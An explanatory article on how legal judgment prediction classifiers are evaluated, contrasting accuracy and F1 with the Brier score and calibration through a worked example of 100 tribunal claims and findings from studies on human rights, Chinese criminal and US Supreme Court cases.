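# Brier score, calibration and F1 in judging text classifiers for legal prediction

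## How text classifiers predict legal outcomes

Legal judgment prediction is the use of statistical models to predict the outcome of a court case from a text that describes it. The models are text classifiers, programs that assign each document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "violation" and "no violation" of a human right. Most of them compute a probability for each category before giving an answer. Researchers nevertheless compare them mainly by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that it finds. Both scores are calculated only from the answers, whereas the Brier score and calibration assess the probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A model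 is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out positive.

The probabilities matter in practice because a claimant with a 55% chance of winning should settle for a very different sum than one with a 95% chance, even though the classifier predicts "win" for both.

Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, trace legal judgment prediction to the 1950s, when researchers fitted regressions to 14 "right to counsel" cases of the US Supreme Court and tested them on 14 others. The survey covers 31 datasets in six languages.

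### From a text to a probability and a label

A classifier first turns the text into numbers. The older way is to count words and short phrases. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained such models on claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their best phrase-counting model used three-word phrases, and training gave each phrase a weight for each outcome. For example, "claimant failed to" had a large weight towards a loss. To get the raw score for an outcome, the model multiplies each phrase's weight by the phrase's prominence in the document, adds up the results, and adds a constant.

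Newer classifiers use a transformer, a neural network that has been trained on a large body of text and represents a passage as a list of several hundred numbers. Court documents are too long for most of these networks. For *LexGLUE*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for comparing models on legal language, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) therefore encoded each paragraph separately and combined the results into one list for the whole case. A final layer then computed one raw score per label.

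A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the raw score and p is the probability. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 0.85 gives 0.70, and 4.60 gives 0.99.

When a case must fall into exactly one of several categories, the softmax function converts the raw scores for all the categories into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "win", "loss" and "other" have raw scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Chalkidis and colleagues used a softmax where each document has a single correct label. For human rights cases, they used a separate sigmoid for each article of the convention, because a state can violate several articles in one case, so the probabilities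 need not add up to 1.

Either formula would turn even random numbers into probabilities, so its output is not necessarily a good estimate. Training adjusts the weights so that the outcomes of the training cases get high probabilities, but whether the probabilities are reliable on new cases has to be measured. Some classifiers don't produce probabilities. The linear support vector machine, a common baseline in this field, returns a signed distance from the boundary between two classes, which has to be converted into a probability afterwards.

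General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a researcher prompts the model to answer only "yes" or "no", the probabilities of those two tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, can serve as the forecast. The researcher can instead ask for a percentage, which the model generates like any other text. This written percentage can differ from the forecast based on token probabilities. Some studies collect neither. Watson and colleagues, for example, instructed the language model DeepSeek to return exactly one of three labels, so they had no probabilities to examine.

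When there are two possible outcomes, a case is labeled positive if its predicted probability is at or above a decision threshold, usually 0.5. With more than two, researchers generally choose the most probable outcome, as in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a study of US lawsuits in which a model computes a probability for each of three outcomes at every filing in a case. Converting probabilities into labels discards information, since probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 lead to the same label as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

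### The main tasks

Most of the research uses cases from two sources. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers and found that 78 used Chinese cases and at least 27 used cases of the European Court of Human Rights.

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In the simplest task, the model receives the facts of a case and predicts whether the court found a violation of any article. The LexGLUE benchmark has about 11,000 of the court's cases and two harder tasks over ten articles. In Task A the model predicts which articles the court found violated, and in Task B it predicts which articles the applicant alleged were violated. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also uses a variant in which the model receives the allegations along with the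 facts and predicts the violations. This is closer to the position of the judges, who know what the applicant has alleged.

The standard source for Chinese criminal cases is the 2018 Chinese AI and Law challenge (CAIL2018). *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection built from 5.7 million criminal documents, with about 1.7 million for training. Contestants had to use the facts of a case to predict the relevant articles of law (out of 183), the charges on which the court convicted the defendant (out of 202) and the length of the prison term.

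Some classifiers judge whether a single sentence from a judicial opinion overrules an earlier decision. *BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) includes this task among its tests, alongside human rights violations. The classifier is judging the legal effect of words a court has already written, not forecasting a dispute. The task belongs here because the classifier still produces a probability and then a label, as it does when predicting outcomes.

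Researchers studying the US Supreme Court usually predict whether it will affirm or reverse the lower court's decision, and some also predict each justice's vote. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, does both with a transformer trained on fifteen years of decisions, filings and oral arguments. The Supreme Court data in LexGLUE are for a different task, classifying cases into 14 subject areas such as civil rights or criminal procedure.

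### Classifying decided cases and forecasting undecided ones

Although these tasks are called prediction, most use text that dates from after the decision, which a lawyer advising a client before the hearing would not have. Researchers usually take the facts of a case from the published judgment, because courts seldom publish what the parties filed.

Medvedeva and McBride explain that the facts in a judgment are not a fair stand-in for the facts as the parties knew them earlier. Each side refines its account in reply to the other, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the court decides what happened where the parties disagree. Until the judgment, an account that the court "did not accept" was just one side's account. The judge also sets out only those facts that bear on the legal rules the court considers relevant.

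Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, proposed separate names for two tasks. Outcome classification labels a case from text written after the decision, while outcome forecasting uses only text that existed before it. The distinction depends on when the text was written, so training on older cases and testing on newer ones does not turn classification into forecasting. LexGLUE splits its human rights cases this way, but the tasks remain classification because the facts come from the judgments.

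The same team measured how much the difference matters. For some applications, the European Court of Human Rights publishes a "communicated case", a summary of the applicant's account with questions to the government, often years before it gives judgment. The researchers trained and tested the same types of model on the same cases twice, once with the facts from the final judgment and once with the communicated case. On judgments from 2019, a transformer model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 values for each class) of 0.92 with the judgment text and 0.64 with the communicated case. The gap was smaller for 2016 to 2018, at 0.16 to 0.18. For 2020, the score was higher with the communicated case (0.60) than with the judgment text (0.56), and the researchers found no explanation.

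Hindsight in the judgment text may not explain the whole gap. The communicated case gives only the applicant's side, so it also contains less of what the judges eventually weighed. Length does not seem to be the cause, because a phrase-counting model did about as well after the researchers trimmed the judgment text to the length of the communicated case.

In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) still call their task on UK Employment Tribunal cases "prediction", on the ground that they deliberately left explicit information about the outcome out of the input. Watson and colleagues later reused summaries of the facts from that project, so their study is a fairly direct test of this justification. Legal annotators reviewed 1,128 test claims, and for 289 of them at least one annotator found language that revealed the outcome.

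Watson and colleagues then had a language model pick out 200 suspect phrases, 4% of the phrases available to their classifier. A classifier restricted to those 200 phrases reached a macro-F1 of 56.07 on a scale of 100, against 62.27 for the full model and about 51 for law PhD students who worked from the same summaries. Removing the phrases and retraining lowered the full model's score only slightly, to 61.62. They conclude that the cleaned summaries still contain a useful signal. That may be right, but their list of phrases is rough. Of the two lawyers who checked a sample, one agreed with the language model on 67% of the phrases and the other on 53%. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like the ordinary name of a type of claim. In addition, the cleaned summaries still come from judgments and may contain cues that nobody listed.

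Few papers actually forecast outcomes. Of the 171 papers Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, 12 used data available before the decision, and only seven of these used text. Accuracies in that group ranged from 56% to 79%, while papers that classify decided cases often report more than 90%. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* is a later example of forecasting. Its model has no access to the filing that records how a lawsuit ended or to anything filed on or after that date.

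The distinction also affects how to interpret a classifier's probabilities. A classifier can be justifiably very confident because the summary contains "claimant failed to", but that confidence doesn't help a claimant whose case hasn't been heard yet.

### Accuracy and F1 as the customary scores

Probabilities have played little part in comparisons of legal models. In CAIL2018, for example, contestants submitted lists of articles and charges without probabilities. The organisers scored both tasks by averaging micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, and macro-F1, which gives a rare charge as much weight as a common one. Including macro-F1 made sense because the ten most common charges covered over 79% of the cases and the ten rarest about 0.12%, so a model could ignore the rare ones and lose almost no accuracy. One leading team had a micro-F1 of 0.962 on charges but a macro-F1 of 0.836.

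Chalkidis and colleagues also cited uneven classes as their reason for scoring all seven LexGLUE datasets by micro- and macro-F1. Their classifiers computed probabilities, through the sigmoids and softmaxes described above, but the published results are based only on the labels derived from those probabilities. On Task A, macro-F1 ranged from 48.9 for the phrase-counting baseline to 64.7 for the best transformer.

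Researchers have continued to judge classifiers by accuracy and F1 through several generations of models. In 2026, Watson and colleagues evaluated every model by macro-F1, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LegalGraphRAG*, compared language models on Chinese criminal charges by accuracy and F1. Stiglitz reports accuracy first, with correct predictions for 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of the cases in the term that began in October 2024.

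Santosh and colleagues complain that most work on predicting case outcomes puts task performance ahead of the reliability of the model's confidence. Azam and colleagues, however, report a Brier score, and Stiglitz also examines calibration. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose language models on every argued merits case of one Supreme Court term and concluded that conventional metrics overstated how well the models did.

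### A test set of 100 claims

A small invented example lets the reader work out each score by hand. Suppose that 100 claims come before a tribunal and 40 succeed, close to the 39.5% win rate in Watson and colleagues' data. The text of each claim shows whether it belongs to a strong group of 50, of which 35 succeed, or a weak group of 50, of which 5 succeed. Nothing in the text separates the winners from the losers within either group. Three models give each claim a probability of success.

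| Group | Claims | Succeed | Fail | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Weak | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | | | |

Real classifiers rarely produce only one or two distinct probabilities, but this simplification doesn't change the formulas. Models A and B sort the claims the same way and differ only in how far their probabilities are from the middle. Model C ignores the text and gives every claim the base rate, the share of all claims that succeed.

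At a threshold of 0.5, models A and B both label all 50 strong claims as successes and all 50 weak claims as failures. Model C labels every claim a failure, but if the threshold drops to 0.40 it labels every claim a success. At the 0.5 threshold, all three models label a weak claim a failure, although model A gives it a 10% chance of success, model B 1% and model C 40%.

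## What accuracy and F1 measure

Once a classifier has turned its probabilities into labels, each case falls into one of four groups. In the tribunal example, a true positive (TP) is a successful claim that the model labels a success, and a false positive (FP) is a failed claim that it labels a success. A false negative (FN) is a successful claim that the model labels a failure, and a true negative (TN) is a failed claim that it labels a failure. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all calculated from the number of cases in each group.

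### From the four counts to F1

At a threshold of 0.5, models A and B label the strong claims as successes and the weak ones as failures, so each has 35 true positives, 15 false positives, 5 false negatives and 45 true negatives.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 80/100 = 0.80
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 35/50 = 0.70
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 35/40 = 0.875
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 70/90 = 0.778

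Precision is the share of predicted successes that are correct, and recall is the share of actual successes that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the list. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of two numbers than the ordinary average does. A model that labels every claim a success has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of these is 0.70, but F1 is 0.571.

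| Model and threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| C at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| C at 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.571 |

Models A and B share a row because their scores in the table are equal. Yet model B gives a 99% chance of success to 15 claims that fail and a 1% chance to 5 that succeed, so its Brier score is worse (0.196, against 0.15 for A). Moving model C's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises its F1 from 0 to 0.571, although its probabilities are unchanged and still don't distinguish between claims.

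*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy, which gives both kinds of error the same weight, suits a decision in which a false positive does as much harm as a false negative. F1 also adds the two errors together in its denominator, but it leaves out true negatives. If the tribunal receives another 900 hopeless claims and the model correctly labels them all failures, accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.98, while F1 stays at 0.778.

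### Averaging over classes

Because F1 ignores true negatives, it also depends on which outcome the researcher calls positive. If "failure" is the positive class, model A has 45 true positives, 5 false positives and 15 false negatives, and its F1 is 90/110, or 0.818. Its macro-F1 is therefore (0.778 + 0.818) / 2 = 0.798.

Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all classes before applying the F1 formula. Each of model A's 20 mistakes is a false positive for one outcome and a false negative for the other, so the pooled counts are 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. Micro-F1 is therefore 160/200, or 0.80, the same as accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that the two are equal whenever each case has exactly one correct label and gets exactly one predicted label. They can differ when a case can have several labels, as when a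 state violates several articles of the human rights convention. Accuracy then counts every article that the model correctly leaves out as a correct prediction, and micro-F1 does not.

Macro-F1 became standard in legal prediction because some classes are very rare. Each of the 202 charges in CAIL2018 counts for 1/202 of macro-F1, so a model that never predicts the ten rarest charges can lose about 5 points of macro-F1 but almost no accuracy.

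This is a sensible reason, but researchers often leave it unstated. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro-F1 was the most common score. About 74% gave no argument for their choice of score or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Fewer than a quarter printed a formula, which matters because two formulas are called macro-F1. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For model A it gives 0.806 instead of 0.798, but the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz cites a team that tuned its system for one formula while the organisers scored it by the other.

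Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, but it can reward improvement on rare classes more than on common ones. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider two labels, one that applies to half the cases and one that applies to a tenth. A model that assigns both labels to every case has F1 values of 0.67 and 0.18, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.42. Because the rare label's F1 starts so low, perfect predictions on that label would raise macro-F1 to about 0.83, whereas perfect predictions on the common label would raise it only to 0.59.

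A rare charge may not occur in a small test set. If the model also never predicts it, the F1 for that charge is 0/0. A common convention sets this score to zero, which lowers the model's macro-F1 even though it made no mistake on the charge. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of when to stop training a classifier, follows this convention.

### Claims that the court rejects

Macro-F1 can show that a model neglects a class only if that class is part of the average. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2023), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, found a large gap of this kind in research on the European Court of Human Rights. In the usual task, the model predicts for each article whether the court found a violation. A "no" can mean that the court rejected the applicant's claim of a violation, or that nobody mentioned the article. The usual labels merge these two results,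 which are very different for the parties.

The researchers extracted the applicants' claims from the court's database, which let them label the rejected claims separately. They then trained transformers on the facts of each case, with one classifier to predict violations and another to predict rejected claims, over 14 articles. BERT, a widely used general transformer that the researchers describe as the leading model for predicting violations, had an F1 of 75.06 (out of 100) on that task and 6.62 on rejected claims. The best of the three transformers on rejected claims, a version of BERT trained on legal text, reached 10.09, below the 11.12 that random guessing achieved.

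A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the gap. For Article 8 (private and family life) and Article 13 (effective remedy), the training data contained more rejected claims than violations, yet the rejected claims were still much harder to predict. Valvoda and colleagues suspect that rejected claims have little in common. A court often finds a violation because the case resembles earlier violations, but it rejects a claim because the case differs from them, and those differences vary. Their best model for rejected claims first predicts which articles the applicant would invoke and then whether the court would agree. It scored 24.01, less than a third of the score on violations.

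These scores are micro-averages over the articles, calculated separately for violations and for rejected claims. Separating them made the failure visible. An F1 for violations alone, whether micro- or macro-averaged, would have missed it because its classes are "violation of Article 3", "violation of Article 6" and so on, with no class for rejected claims. The unweighted mean of BERT's scores on violations and rejected claims would have been about 41, which would at least have prompted questions.

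### Labeling every case positive

A classifier that labels every case positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). This is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.18 when the base rate is 0.1. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore far better than labeling every case positive when one case in ten is positive, but only slightly better when half are.

Accuracy and F1 can be high for a useless classifier on human rights cases, because most of them end in a violation. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, examined the choice of score on 14,910 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, of which 81.55% found at least one violation. A program that predicts "violation" every time, using no information about the case, would have an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 of 89.83%. Steging and colleagues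 note that this F1 is higher than the best published result they list, 88.3%, though the comparison is loose because that result comes from a different test set.

They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and by convention it is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. One study discarded violation cases at random until half of the remaining cases were violations. On this balanced data, always answering "violation" gives 50% accuracy, and the study's four models scored between 69.3% and 72.6% on whether the court found any violation.

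Balancing the data removes most of the need for MCC. If the classes are equal in size and the errors fall evenly on both, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 71% corresponds to an MCC of 0.42. MCC is more useful on the original, imbalanced data. Steging and colleagues also reject macro-F1, arguing that it ignores true negatives. That is true of the F1 of a single class, but macro-F1 averages the F1 of both outcomes, and the true negatives of one are the true positives of the other. The program that always answers "violation" has an F1 of 0 on the other outcome, which lowers its macro-F1 to about 45%.

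Opitz shows that an additional error can sometimes raise MCC. MCC also depends only on the labels, so models A and B tie again, at 0.61.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Researchers can choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 instead of using 0.5. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated model, this threshold is half of the highest F1 the model can reach.

Labeling one more case positive raises F1, on average, only if the probability p that the case is positive exceeds half the current F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of cases the model labels positive plus the number that are positive. The extra label therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the additions exceeds the fraction, so 2p must exceed the current F1.

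Model A is calibrated, because 70% of its strong claims and 10% of its weak claims succeed, as it predicts. Its best F1 is 0.778, so its best threshold is half that, 0.389, which only the strong claims exceed. Model C is also calibrated, but its best F1 is 0.571 and its best threshold is 0.286, which every claim exceeds. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that a model that gives every case the same probability maximises its expected F1 by labeling every case positive, however rare the positives are.

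The threshold implies a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. At a threshold of 0.389, one missed success counts as much as about 1.6 false alarms, and at 0.286 it counts as much as 2.5. These ratios follow from how well the model separates the claims, not from any choice by the tribunal, and a worse model gets a lower threshold. To maximise F1, a researcher should label a new claim with a 35% chance of success as a failure if it joins model A's list and as a success if it joins model C's. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about macro-F1 in medicine, where the reward for labeling one patient correctly depends on all the other patients in the data.

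Keeping the threshold at 0.5 avoids this, but F1 then favors models that overstate the chances of success. Model C gives every claim the true average probability of 40% and has an F1 of 0. A model that gave every claim 60% would overstate the average but have an F1 of 0.571.

The effect can be extreme for rare classes. Lipton and colleagues built a model to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, and set a separate threshold for each term to maximise macro-F1. The model had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so their thresholds dropped close to zero. It tagged 980 test articles "Platypus", nearly as many as the 1,063 it tagged "Adult". With a list of criminal charges, the same procedure could assign an obscure offence to a large share of defendants while improving macro-F1.

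### When F1 is a suitable score

F1 comes from research on document search. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, who wanted a single number for the quality of search results. The measure leaves out true negatives by design. In search, these are the irrelevant documents that the engine correctly leaves out. Their number is enormous and often unknown, and adding more of them should not improve the score.

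Christen and colleagues argue that researchers later applied F1 to problems where the original reasoning for it fails, often with no justification beyond custom. In a court case, a respondent facing a claim that will fail has as much interest in a correct forecast as a claimant whose claim will succeed.

They also object that classifiers that behave very differently can have the same F1. In one of their examples, two classifiers label the same 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive. The first has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, so its positive labels are nearly always right but it misses about a third of the positives. The second has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. Both have an F1 of 0.769. A law firm that works on a no-win, no-fee basis would probably prefer the first, and a legal aid office that wants to turn away as few good claims as possible would prefer the second.

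A more technical objection is that F1 weights precision and recall differently for different classifiers. F1 equals a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall in which the weight on recall is precision / (precision + recall). That weight is 0.59 for the first classifier and 0.41 for the second, so the comparison uses a different standard for each. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. A defender of F1 could fairly answer that the harmonic mean treats precision and recall alike for every classifier, and that the shifting weights appear only when F1 is rewritten as an arithmetic mean. But the threshold result supports the same objection without any rewriting, because the penalty for a missed positive still changes with the model.

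Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but Christen and colleagues point out that F1, the harmonic mean of the two, does not. They suggest a measure that is easier to interpret, F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the share of correct labels among the cases that are positive or that the model labels positive. For model A, F* is 35/55, or 0.64. F* always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, so it does not address the other objections to F1.

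F1 can still be appropriate where only the positives matter, and Christen and colleagues accept that use. For example, a lawyer searching for sentences that overrule an earlier decision wants to find most of them without many false hits, and doesn't care how many other sentences the classifier correctly rejected. Predicting violated articles is a mixed case. Leaving out true negatives prevents a model from inflating its score with articles that nobody raised, but it also leaves out correct predictions of rejected claims, which Valvoda and colleagues found very hard to predict. The argument for using F1 in document search doesn't apply to a tribunal claim that must either succeed or fail.

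Christen and colleagues advise researchers who use F1 to report precision and recall next to it. Those two figures would distinguish the paper's two example classifiers, but not models A and B, which have the same precision and the same recall.

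## What the Brier score measures

Unlike accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, the Brier score separates models A and B, because it compares each probability with the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability of a positive outcome that the model gave case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome was positive and 0 if it was not. The score ranges from 0, the best, to 1, which a model gets if it assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong outcome in every case.

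If a model gives a claim a 70% chance, the squared error is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 when the claim succeeds and 0.70² = 0.49 when it fails. The same calculation for every kind of claim in the tribunal example gives these squared errors:

| Group and outcome | Claims | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, succeeds | 35 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.36 |
| Strong, fails | 15 | 0.49 | 0.9801 | 0.16 |
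| Weak, succeeds | 5 | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 0.36 |
| Weak, fails | 45 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (mean over 100 claims) | 100 | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.240 |

Model B is almost exactly right about 80 claims, and their squared errors add up to less than 0.01. Nearly all of its score comes from the other 20 claims, each of which has a squared error of 0.98.

### From weather forecasts to court cases

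Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He was worried about hedging, because under the scoring schemes of the time a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed.

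His formula covers any number of classes, provided that exactly one of them occurs:

P = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave class j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. This version runs from 0 to 2, because a forecaster who is certain of the wrong class is off by 1 on that class and by 1 on the class that occurred. With two classes the two errors are equal in size, so the original score is twice the binary one. Model A's 0.150 becomes 0.300, and the 0.19 that Brier calculated for ten actual rain forecasts would be 0.095 on the binary scale. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which version each paper uses.

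The original version of the Brier score suits legal tasks with several mutually exclusive outcomes. If a model gives "win", "loss" and "other" probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 and the claimant wins, the score is 0.43² + 0.35² + 0.08² = 0.31. If the claimant loses, the score is 0.75, and if the outcome is "other", it is 1.29.

Human rights cases do not fit this formula, since a state can violate several articles at once. A researcher can instead treat each article as a separate yes-or-no question and average the binary scores over the articles. Like accuracy, this average can make a model that ignores the text look good when some classes are rare, because rare articles produce tiny scores. Suppose that one article is violated in half the cases and nine others in 2% of cases each. A model that predicts those rates for every case scores 0.25 on the common article and 0.02 on each of the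 others, for an average of 0.043.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose that a claim has a true probability q of succeeding and that a model states p. With probability q the claim succeeds and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it fails and the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last form follows from adding and subtracting q². Its first term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. Its second term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability.

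For a strong claim in the tribunal example, q is 0.70 and the first term is 0.21. Model A adds nothing to it. Model B, which predicts 0.99, adds 0.29² = 0.084, and model C, which predicts 0.40, adds 0.30² = 0.090. Their errors on strong claims are about the same size, but model B's prediction is too high and model C's is too low. Model B scores better than model C overall because it is off by only 9 points on weak claims, while model C is off by 30.

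Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score, as with the Brier score.

The Brier score has to square the errors because, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, absolute errors would reward extreme forecasts of 0 or 1. For a claim with a 70% chance, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a model that predicts 70% and 0.30 for one that predicts 100%. On the tribunal's claims, the mean absolute error is 0.30 for model A and 0.21 for model B, so the overconfident model B would score better.

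Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. A model that gives the strong claims any probability from 0.50 to 1 labels them successes and is correct on 70% of them, so giving exactly 0.70 does not improve its accuracy. At other thresholds, accuracy is not proper. Model C gives every claim 40%, the overall success rate, so at a threshold of 0.40 it labels them all successes and has an accuracy of 0.40. If it understated their chances at 39%, its accuracy would rise to 0.60. F1 is not proper even at a threshold of 0.5, because model C would raise its F1 by overstating every claim's chances, as the previous section showed.

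Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested this by simulation in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, whose true risks of disease they knew, and compared a model that predicted those risks exactly with ten distorted versions of it. They used a threshold of 0.10, which suits a disease where a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. One distorted model cut every risk below the average of about 30% to a tenth of its value and raised the others above 90%. Another did the same but divided the risks at 50%.

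| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.177 |
| Distorted around 30% | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.270 |
| Distorted around 50% | 0.437 | 0.737 | 0.232 |

No distorted model had a better Brier score than the true one. The gain in F1 came from moving patients with risks between 10% and 30% below the threshold, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to 30%. A 30% threshold is close to half the resulting F1, as the result of Lipton and colleagues would suggest. If the researchers had chosen the best threshold for each model, the true and distorted models would have tied on F1, because both rank the patients in the same order. The gain could therefore be blamed on the fixed threshold, but even with the best thresholds, F1 would still not penalize the distorted model for predicting a risk above 90% for a patient whose risk is 35%.

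### What to compare a score with

A Brier score means little until compared with the score of a forecaster that ignores the cases. For example, a forecaster that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.5 on every case, so it always scores 0.25.

This is a fair reference only if the two outcomes are equally common. If a share r of cases is positive and a forecaster gives every case the same probability c, the formula from the proof gives a score of r(1 − r) + (c − r)². The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate, which scores r(1 − r). For the tribunal this is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, the same as model C's score. When 5% of cases are positive, the best constant forecast scores 0.0475.

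The Brier skill score measures the proportional improvement over this reference:

BSS = 1 − BS / (r(1 − r))

- Model A: 1 − 0.150/0.24 = 0.375
- Model B: 1 − 0.196/0.24 = 0.183
- Model C: 1 − 0.240/0.24 = 0

A skill score of 0 means the model does no better than the base rate, and a negative score means it does worse. Model A's 0.375 is the highest any model can be expected to reach on these claims, because nothing in the text separates winners from losers within a group.

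The reference matters a lot for human rights cases. In the data of Steging and colleagues, 81.55% of judgments found a violation. A program that gave every case an 81.55% probability of a violation would have a Brier score of 0.150, the same as model A's on the tribunal claims, but a skill score of 0.

Brier noticed that the reference is slightly unfair, because a forecaster does not know the base rate of the test period in advance and has to rely on past frequencies. In his example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while forecasting a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. For a legal classifier, the past frequency is the base rate in the training data. If 30% of earlier tribunal claims had succeeded, always forecasting 30% would score 0.25 on the test claims instead of 0.24, and model A's skill would be 0.40.

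A Brier score can make a model look better than it is when most test questions have the same answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six language models for probabilities on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. They gave the models only the question and no access to news. On the roughly 1,500 questions that closed from the end of June 2025, the smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. However, about two-thirds of the questions had the same answer, so always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216, and Qwen 7B's skill was about −0.08. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 0.11 to 0.15.

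Li and colleagues also compared questions that closed before 2025 with later ones. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.207 on the earlier questions to 0.193 on the later ones, but the later questions were also more lopsided, so the reference score fell from 0.233 to 0.215. The model's skill fell from 0.112 to 0.102.

### Common misreadings

An ideal model states the true probability q of each outcome, so its expected Brier score is the average of q(1 − q), which is 0 only if every outcome is certain. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) includes the expectation that an ideal model will score 0 among several mistakes from clinical research, which are just as easy to make with legal data. When Hoessly simulated cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an ideal model had a median score of 0.167. He regards an observed score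 of 0 as a likely sign of an error.

For legal classifiers, a score close to 0 may instead mean that the input text reveals the outcome, as annotators found in some of the tribunal summaries.

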